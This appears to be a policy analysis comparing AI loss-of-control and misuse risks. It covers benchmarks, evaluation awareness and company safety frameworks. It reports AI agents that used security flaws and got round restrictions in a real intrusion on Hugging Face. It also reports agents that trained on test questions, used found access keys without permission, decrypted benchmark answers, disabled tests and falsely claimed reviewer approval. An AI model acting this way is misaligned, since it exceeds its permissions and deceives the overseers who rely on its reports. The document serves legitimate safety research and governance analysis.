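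The defences against misuse and loss of control also overlap. Anthropic found that its filters against using Claude for cyberattacks would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that the instructions and software in the public version of ChatGPT could make its agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The companies had left these protections out to measure what a model could do without them. Testing for misuse thus created an opportunity for loss of control, and the remaining defences, such as isolation from the internet and live monitoring, had to work without the model's cooperation.

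Whether the incident was misuse or a failure of control hardly mattered to Hugging Face at first, because it had to get the intruders out whether or not a person had sent them. The distinction matters more for prevention. Closing malicious customers' accounts would not have prevented this attack, because the user was OpenAI's own research department. The incident is best classified as a failure of control that caused a cyberattack.

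### What it changes in the February assessment

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 treated loss of control as a hypothetical scenario that would require abilities well beyond those of existing systems. The February 2026 edition noted that the relevant abilities had improved in tests. It still held that loss of control would take a combination of abilities that systems at the time lacked, and that there was too little evidence to predict how those abilities would develop.

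Five months later, OpenAI's agents combined several of these abilities outside a test environment. They found previously unknown security flaws, got round restrictions and pursued a plan for days, dividing the work so that no single agent had to do it all. They recorded what they learned on the message board, so others could continue where they had left off. A group of agents can therefore keep a project going for longer than any of its members, so the February judgement that agents could not work alone for long periods matters less than it seemed to.

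The incident is consistent with the view that a lasting loss of control would require more than happened here. The agents often got in one another's way, and they spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. They also did not face a determined effort to remove them. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developer's computers, in networks that are hard to contain. The July agents did not do this, but they apparently did not try, so the incident is weak evidence that they could not.

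It is also unclear from the incident how common the tendency needed for loss of control is. Most of the agents were trying to cheat on a test, though some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information that might be useful to the group. OpenAI concludes that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

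Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the incident as a one-off because the test was unusual and controls have since improved. The cases at Anthropic and AISI suggest that attacks on real targets are not unique to this incident. However, neither organisation found hundreds of agents working together, so the scale of the cooperation may have been a one-off.

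## What benchmarks test: an audit against the EU's list of risks

Developers usually publish a new model's scores on well-known benchmarks, so any neglect of loss of control should show up in what those benchmarks test. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the EU's voluntary code of practice. Besides four main risks, the code lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as carry out cyberattacks) and nine propensities (things it is likely to do, such as discriminate). No question tested for three of the capabilities most closely tied to loss of control: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and AI research.

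### How the audit worked

Prandi and colleagues listed the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google mention in their public documents. They chose five that seemed likely to be relevant to the code and added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. The largest is MMLU, with 115,700 exam-style questions in 57 subjects. BBQ has 58,492 questions about social bias. The others are CommonsenseQA; Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks; and TruthfulQA, which has questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods.

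Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, labeled every question with the capabilities and tendencies it tested. A capability counted if the question tested it directly, required it for a correct answer, or was mainly about it. For example, Gemini labeled a puzzle about pushing a boulder across a grid as a test of long-term planning. A question could have several labels.

To check Gemini's labels, five researchers labelled 597 of the questions. Gemini found 76% of the capabilities they listed, and 78% of the capabilities Gemini listed matched theirs. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.75 between Gemini and the researchers for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

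Those are good results, but they reveal little about rare categories. Gemini classified only 48 questions in the whole collection as being about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. If that count is right, a sample of 597 would contain 0.15 of them on average, so the researchers probably never saw one. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zero counts would hold even if the judge made many errors. They are right if the errors are random. If there were just five questions on evading oversight, a judge that missed 24% of such questions at random would miss all five less than once in a thousand times, but a judge that applied the wrong definition of the category could easily miss them all.

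| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Cyberattack | 31 |
| CBRN weapons | 17 |
| Power-seeking or harmful resistance | 15 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
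| AI research | 0 |

Even the largest numbers overstate how much the benchmarks cover. Most of the questions classed as testing hallucination are ordinary MMLU exam questions, which count because a wrong answer states something false.

### Misuse in the same tables

Seven more of the 13 capabilities had between 5 and 277 questions each, including the two main misuse capabilities, cyberattack and CBRN weapons. Those two together account for about one question in 4,000. That is more than zero, but 17 questions about four kinds of weapon are too few for any developer to judge how dangerous a model is. The audit therefore shows that these benchmarks neglected both misuse and loss of control in favour of false statements, bias and unreliability, but it is poor evidence that they neglected loss of control more than misuse.

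Prandi and colleagues also counted the questions relevant to each of the code's main risks. Loss of control accounted for 0.4% of all questions, cyberattack for 0.8%, CBRN weapons for 1.7% and harmful manipulation for 88%. This ranking, with loss of control last, depends on which capabilities and tendencies the researchers assigned to each risk, since the code does not specify this. For example, the same 1,353 questions about lawlessness count towards both cyberattack and CBRN weapons, and they make up 85% of the cyberattack total. Of the 844 questions assigned to loss of control, 813 concern misalignment, and most of those come from philosophy exams, but a model could answer every question about ethical theory correctly and still pursue aims that nobody intended.

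The counts also depend on the choice of benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but Prandi and colleagues left these out of the six. Including them would have raised the count for misuse. The researchers also excluded programming benchmarks because they considered them to have little to do with safety. Much of AI research is programming, so the zero for AI research partly reflects that decision.

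### Specialised tests

Public question sets may be the wrong way to test for either risk. A multiple-choice question can test whether a model can identify how a toxin works, but not whether it can copy itself to another computer. To find that out, testers have to give the model a computer and watch what it does. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies arrange such tests, often confidentially, with organisations like METR and Apollo Research. They object that confidential tests do not give the public a common standard. This is a fair complaint about accountability, but it does not show that these risks go untested.

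Specialised tests provide better evidence for the claim of neglect. Vanschoren's study for the European Commission, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), described cybersecurity testing as "quite mature" and testing for loss of control as still in its early stages. Several efforts to test for CBRN risks were under way. This overview was brief and did not count the tests. Its only example for loss of control was METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time. An agent with a longer time horizon would be harder to control, but also more useful to a hacker. More specific tests already existed, however, for AI research and replication.

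#### AI research

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, gives AI agents and human experts the same seven research engineering tasks and compares their scores after equal amounts of time. In METR's original results, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents at eight hours and twice as high at 32 hours. Those agents are now two years old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

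*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can carry out the whole of post-training, the stage of development that turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small raw model, a benchmark on which to improve it and ten hours on one powerful chip. In March 2026 the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that companies had post-trained.

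By November the gap was smaller. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised one raw model's score from 4.5% to 36.5%, about four fifths of the way to the official version's 44.8%. This result covers a single raw model and is not directly comparable with the March average. The agent's version beat the official one at using software tools, by 93.5% to 84%, but scored only 13.6% against 49.2% on open-ended requests. As in other parts of AI research, agents seem to do best where success is easy to check.

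Researchers can treat a high score on PostTrainBench as a warning or as a goal. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several methods for raising the score and adds practice tasks on which agents can learn to post-train other models. Few developers would publish practice tasks for a test of weapons-making. Counting tests for self-improvement would therefore overstate how much attention the risk gets, because some of that work is meant to bring self-improvement about.

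#### Replication

The UK AI Security Institute created RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself without human help. These skills include passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, and today's models may well do better.

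That does not mean they could replicate 60% of the time, because a model would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time, though it might be able to retry failed steps. The models were also better at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

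AISI's tests for misuse come closer to real conditions. It had people carry out some of the laboratory instructions that models wrote, to check them. In another study, people without scientific training tried to write instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those with only the internet. By contrast, AISI warns that RepliBench uses simplified versions of real tasks, so a model that passes might still fail outside the test.

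### Why a tendency is harder to test than an ability

A single success under fair conditions can show that a model has an ability, such as copying itself to a new server. One good or bad result is little evidence of a tendency, which is how often a model does something and in which circumstances.

Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out. If a model never resists shutdown in 1,000 tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, the model would resist about 3,000 times in a million similar situations in real use. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful for the situations that matter most.

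Testers sometimes discover a tendency while measuring an ability. PostTrainBench was supposed to measure whether agents could do research, but it also showed how some of them behave when a shortcut is available. Some agents trained their models on the test questions. Others downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission.

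Tests for misuse can concentrate on what a model is able to do, but tests for loss of control also have to cover what it tends to do. The evidence on loss of control is therefore weaker, even where both risks have the same number of tests.

### What it means that models recognise tests

Newer models recognise tests more often, which makes their good behaviour in tests harder to trust. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that it had recognised a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure for three earlier Claude models was between 32% and 36%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising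 tests to nearly matching US models within a few months.

These figures do not show whether recognising a test made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the effect of telling models that they were in a test, using a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the start said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

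*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its behaviour, and giving it a false purpose made it behave worse. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning it would otherwise obey.

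The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because peralice's line also told the model what was being measured. If a model's behavior depends on what it guesses a safety test is for, recognizing the test may improve its result when it guesses correctly and worsen it when it guesses wrong. Testers therefore cannot correct for recognition just by assuming that models are somewhat worse than they look.

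Recognising a test can also distort measurements of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. This makes a model look more capable than it is. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, has the opposite effect. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to, but its search of more than 2,700 test transcripts found no model that reasoned about doing so unprompted. The search covered only what the models wrote, so it could have missed sandbagging that they didn't mention in their written reasoning.

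Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of overstating success. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test, then quietly disabled it. Such records show how agents behave in situations nobody staged, but an agent in an ordinary coding session rarely has the chance to do catastrophic damage.

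## Company safety rules: biological weapons and self-improvement compared

The leading AI companies set out how they would respond to test results in their safety frameworks, which tie capability thresholds to safeguards. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the document but had not published a replacement by early December. All three frameworks are voluntary, though laws in California and the EU now require large developers to publish rules of this kind.

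Each framework covers biological weapons, a misuse risk, and AI that automates AI research, the most worrying route to loss of control. For either rule to work, a company must set a threshold, be able to test whether a model has reached it, have a safeguard that reduces the danger, and not proceed until that safeguard is in place.

### Biological weapons: from threshold to release

Anthropic went through all these steps in May 2025. Its threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, Anthropic could release a model only if the model was far enough below the threshold, or if the company had added stronger safeguards and checked that the model did not need even more.

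The burden of proof mattered most. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required its staff to show that a model was well below the threshold, and they could not show this for Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people planning how to obtain a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model as people who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though the trial did not prove that it had. On May 22, 2025, it released the model with the stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent.

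Anthropic had described the planned safeguards seven months earlier. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, scan requests and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. Slower monitoring looks for what the classifiers missed. Vetted researchers can get exemptions. Staff respond quickly when someone finds a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's restrictions. Security measures protect the model's weights from theft.

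Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a weapon was more likely to come from a jailbreak available to many users than from theft by one of a few employees. That is sensible for biological weapons, but it was a weakness that Anthropic could relax its own rule just before the rule applied.

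Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and now promises to keep protections at least as strong as those of 2025, but says it cannot guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting. A second threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic would then extend its safeguards to more kinds of request and advise governments on detecting the most likely threats.

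The safeguards have also become easier to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system's results with the outsiders' results on Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic judged the comparison itself, but the goal was one it could clearly have missed.

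### Self-improvement: a threshold that is hard to test

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, which requires AI either to replace its researchers, at up to five times their cost, or to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together equal a ninefold increase in computing power. Two years of such progress in one year would equal an 81-fold increase.

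Anthropic has had to explain or change this definition twice since February, and writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The first wording could have meant a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar than a doubling of progress. The July version made clear that AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown. If ideas became so hard to find that progress would have halved without AI, and AI brought it back to its old pace, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend would give no reason to expect an acceleration. This makes sense for detecting an intelligence explosion but less sense for control, since people might be supervising just as little of the research as they would in an explosion.

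Anthropic's safety rules no longer include an early warning level for automated research. From March 2025, the company had a separate threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it rewrote the rules and kept only the higher threshold for research. Regular reports on misalignment now cover part of what the old rule required, and Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds.

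The doubt about Opus 4.6 resembled the doubt about Opus 4 and biological weapons, and Anthropic was cautious both times. With Opus 4, it switched on barriers that block dangerous requests. But with Opus 4.6, it published the kind of risk report the threshold would have required, which can reveal a danger but doesn't stop a model from doing anything.

#### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

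*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical level comes too late. At five times the 2024 pace, seven months would bring as much progress as almost three years at the 2024 pace before the rule applied. OpenAI has also not defined what counts as a generation or how long "several months" is. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic would be around the threshold under Anthropic's policy but well short of Critical under OpenAI's, although the same rate of progress should be about as dangerous at either company.

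In the published safety tests of GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only category OpenAI tracks that had no external evaluators. The critique proposes a halt once AI agents can succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months, as measured by an independent body. That would be a clearer threshold, but tests that long are expensive, and they measure what a model can do rather than how much it speeds up research.

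#### What crossing the line requires

OpenAI's High level for biological weapons requires both security for the model's weights and protection against misuse of the released model. The High level for self-improvement requires only security, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Good security makes it harder for a rival or a hostile government to steal a model that is good at research, but it does little to limit what the model does inside OpenAI.

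When OpenAI published the framework, it had not specified the safeguards required at the Critical level for any category. It has since had to do so for cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI had already paused part of its work on Astra, and it prepared stronger safeguards for the release. The company therefore has a precedent for applying the hardest part of its framework to a misuse capability, which it lacked for self-improvement.

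Anthropic asks more of itself at the research threshold than OpenAI does at High. It plans to log all critical AI development, a state it calls "eyes on everything", and to use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and regular tests of its models' alignment. It goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry, which include making even a company's chief executive unable to bypass the rules on using a model, and having safety researchers allow for the possibility that AI has tampered with their evidence. As written, these measures are stricter than anything Anthropic asks for biological weapons. But Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't, and none of its planned measures directly limits the pace of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework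 by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to propose a policy on the pace of development early in 2027.

#### A decision that comes too late

Most people can misuse a model only after its release, so delaying release until the safeguards are ready protects against most of that danger. Self-improvement happens during internal deployment, possibly months before anyone has to decide whether to release the model.

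Companies have started to address the risks of models used internally. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. By then, people may have been using the model for weeks, and if progress were twice as fast as normal, 30 days would bring two months' worth. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced research abilities.

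OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of its framework. After the Hugging Face incident, the company made monitoring compulsory, including for training runs. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Such a rule would require the decision during training, where self-improvement happens, but OpenAI was still writing it.

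Who makes the decision is also a problem for both risks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety group. At Google DeepMind, outsiders cannot tell which body could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

### Where misalignment fits

An AI system that is good at research is dangerous mainly if it is also misaligned or if people cannot keep up with it. Company safety frameworks treat misalignment less consistently than they treat biological weapons or self-improvement.

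Anthropic's threshold is a system with enough access, independence and skill at deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that such a system won't do this. Anthropic itself promises regular reports on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk. It also expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry, but doesn't guarantee this because models may become better at recognising and manipulating tests.

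OpenAI divides risks into tracked categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, and research categories, which it studies without the same binding commitments. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement are tracked. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the research categories include whether a model can hide its abilities, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent a shutdown. The framework in force still has less binding rules for these abilities, which are among those most closely tied to loss of control.

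One reason is how OpenAI chooses which risks to track. According to The Decoder, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Requiring a risk to be measurable avoids rules that nobody could enforce because they couldn't tell when a threshold had been crossed. But it also means that the risks researchers find hardest to test get the weakest rules, however severe they are.

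The division is less strict than it looks. A model at the High level for cyberattacks probably also needs safeguards against its own misalignment before OpenAI can use it widely inside the company. In its new monitoring, OpenAI looks for attempts to defeat safeguards, and its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes loss of control among the risks it covers for legal purposes. OpenAI therefore does more about these risks than its main framework requires, and could do less without breaking it.

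Google DeepMind treated misalignment as a separate risk category with its own capability levels until April 2026, when it merged the category with AI research, as *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains. The merger makes some sense, since an AI that does much of a company's research has the best opportunity to undermine control. But it could leave a gap if a misaligned model did damage elsewhere, such as while running a customer's computer systems. The same analysis calls the new version's tighter security and extra set of capability levels improvements, but finds that Google still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

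| Company and risk | Threshold | Test | Required safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: biological weapons | Yes, for known and new weapons | Yes | Classifiers, access controls and security |
| Anthropic: AI research | Yes | No fixed test; a judgement about the pace of progress | Logging, security research, alignment tests and reports |
| Anthropic: misalignment | Yes, but only in general terms | Tests of abilities and tendencies | Regular public reports |
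| OpenAI: biological weapons | Yes | Yes, partly by outsiders | Security and protection against misuse |
| OpenAI: AI research | Yes | Yes, but only by OpenAI for GPT-5.5 | Security at the High level |
| OpenAI: misalignment | No | Under study | None of its own; some through the cyberattack category |
| Google DeepMind: biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind: AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes, including for large-scale internal use |
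| Google DeepMind: misalignment | Merged with AI research | Merged with AI research | Merged with AI research |

A "yes" in the table means only that the company has a rule, and rules differ in quality, but the pattern is fairly clear. All three companies have a full set of thresholds, tests and safeguards for biological weapons. All three also have thresholds for AI research, but the tests or safeguards that follow are weaker, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the three risks, misalignment has the least definite rules.

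Meta's first framework, in 2025, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The company has since added provisions on loss of control. xAI included loss of control in August 2025 but measured it partly by how often a model lied on one honesty benchmark. A model passed if it lied less than half the time, a standard that was very unlikely to detect a capable system that behaved well only until it had an opportunity to do harm. By mid-2026 xAI had published no results on its models' ability to do AI research, and it had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so its thresholds were not binding for any risk.

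### Weaker promises to pause

A company can pause as a last resort when its other safeguards aren't ready. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research institute.

Anthropic withdrew that unconditional promise in February 2026. Besides its argument about less careful competitors, it said that a company that stopped alone would lose its chance to do safety research. The policy now commits Anthropic to a delay in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and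 Anthropic cannot yet match them.

Both situations are unlikely. Several companies are trying to automate research, and Anthropic would struggle to show that none of them was close. The second situation requires good safety practice from every serious competitor, including any that publishes very little. Anthropic stresses that it may also pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. The company can therefore still act well, but it doesn't have to tell outsiders in advance when it will.

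OpenAI made its rules depend on competitors earlier, in 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar protections. Fortune (2025) reported that this could allow OpenAI to release even a model posing a "critical" risk, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges.

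These changes apply equally to biological weapons and self-improvement, but they matter more for self-improvement. A company that cannot pause can still run classifiers that block questions about weapons, but it has no equally tested safeguard if its models are improving faster than people can study them.

Companies sometimes pause without having promised to. OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face incident, and its pause included two weeks without reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. That was a real sacrifice, and it is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than a promise would have been. But OpenAI acted only after the break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

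### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reviewed evidence collected up to June 3, before the Hugging Face incident and the current version of Anthropic's policy. The grades run from A+ to F, and each is an average of the reviewers' scores.

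| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F | C- to F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | D- to F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | D- to F |
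| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D to D- |

Each of the three leading companies got its lowest grade in existential safety, and the other six failed that domain. On the institute's scale, where an A is worth 4 points, the nine companies average 0.4 for existential safety. The next lowest domain, governance and accountability, averages about 1.0.

The domain's four indicators cover a company's strategy for preventing an existential catastrophe, its internal monitoring and control of models, its own technical safety research, and its support for research elsewhere. The reviewers recognised some serious attempts but called them "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the industry's reliance on reading models' internal activity and written reasoning, because detecting a dangerous model does not stop it.

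These grades can't show that companies give loss of control less attention than misuse, because the index has no domain for misuse. Tests for weapons and for self-improvement both count towards risk assessment, and rules about both count towards safety frameworks. The institute even gives Anthropic's classifiers, which were built to stop people making weapons, as an example of constructive work on existential safety.

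A good grade is also harder to earn for existential safety than for information sharing. A company can share information by publishing documents it already has, but existential safety requires a convincing plan for controlling systems that don't yet exist, and nobody has one. A D+ could therefore reflect an unsolved problem as well as a lack of effort. An F for six companies is harder to excuse, since a company can monitor its models and support outside research without such a plan. The grades are better evidence of a gap between the top three companies and the rest than of a gap in how companies treat the two risks.

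The institute is not a neutral observer either. It campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and companies can gain credit in the index for endorsing a statement on superintelligence it organised in October 2025. In November 2026 the institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The independent panel and the published evidence partly offset this. But the institute chose the domains, and the reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator and kept their individual grades confidential.

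### METR's review of a low risk

In its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It judged that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act in secret. It also thought severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, because its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests gave little sign of it. If both judgements were wrong, Anthropic argued, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent the worst outcomes.

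In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

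This agreement is less reassuring than it first appears. Anthropic's policy allows a safety argument to rely heavily on a model's limited abilities while the danger is only just plausible, so the company did not break its rules. But that argument weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the safeguards do not improve at least as quickly, the argument could fail within a few model generations without any single test showing a sharp change.

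The review had limits of its own. Jurkovic and his co-authors worked only from the internal version of the report, and they describe their assessment as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. Still, a critic is in a weak position when the company can block its work, even if the company never does.

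### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic changed these terms in October 2026. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company gave six METR staff hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic cannot veto what these evaluators publish about risk, though it can require narrow redactions. This is considerably better than reviewing a written report, because someone inside the company can find out whether staff actually read the monitor's alerts, which a report may not mention.

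OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Each assesses, within an agreed scope, OpenAI's safeguards, monitoring or the alignment of its models. The rules include a secure place to work on site, a way to settle disputes, and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

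Loss of control gets at least as much attention as biological weapons when it comes to outside scrutiny. Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a heavily redacted risk report if any model the report covers crosses the threshold for automated research. Crossing a biological weapons threshold does not trigger this requirement. The requirement may not apply yet, because Anthropic's November announcement was not about any model it had released.

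Embedded evaluators could also supply the test that the research threshold lacks. They can monitor how much of the work AI does, how long people spend checking it, and whether progress is speeding up. If they found that Anthropic's researchers had lost track of what their models were doing, they could publish a warning but could not stop a training run. The chief executive and the safety officer would still decide whether to continue.

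## What researchers study: a count of 55,794 papers

A company can only require safeguards that someone knows how to build, so its rules depend on what researchers have studied. A 2026 count covers every main-conference paper since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Of the 55,794 papers, 2,328 (4.2%) are about AI safety. Whether these safety papers neglect loss of control depends mostly on which subjects count as work on it.

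### How the count worked

An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; ethics and fairness; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects.

Safety papers made up 0.3% of the total in 2019, 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026. Their annual number rose from 9 to 999 over the same period, and the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. Three quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 or 2026, so the totals mostly reflect recent work.

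The count doesn't divide the subjects by risk, but most of them bear mainly on either loss of control or misuse.

| Main risk | Subject | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Interpretability | Studying what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Loss of control | Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Loss of control | Scalable oversight | Supervising systems more capable than the supervisor | 164 |
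| Loss of control | Monitoring | Watching a model's actions or reasoning for problems | 53 |
| Loss of control | Scheming and deception | Studying whether models hide their aims | 34 |
| Loss of control | Agent foundations | Developing theories of how agents pursue goals | 27 |
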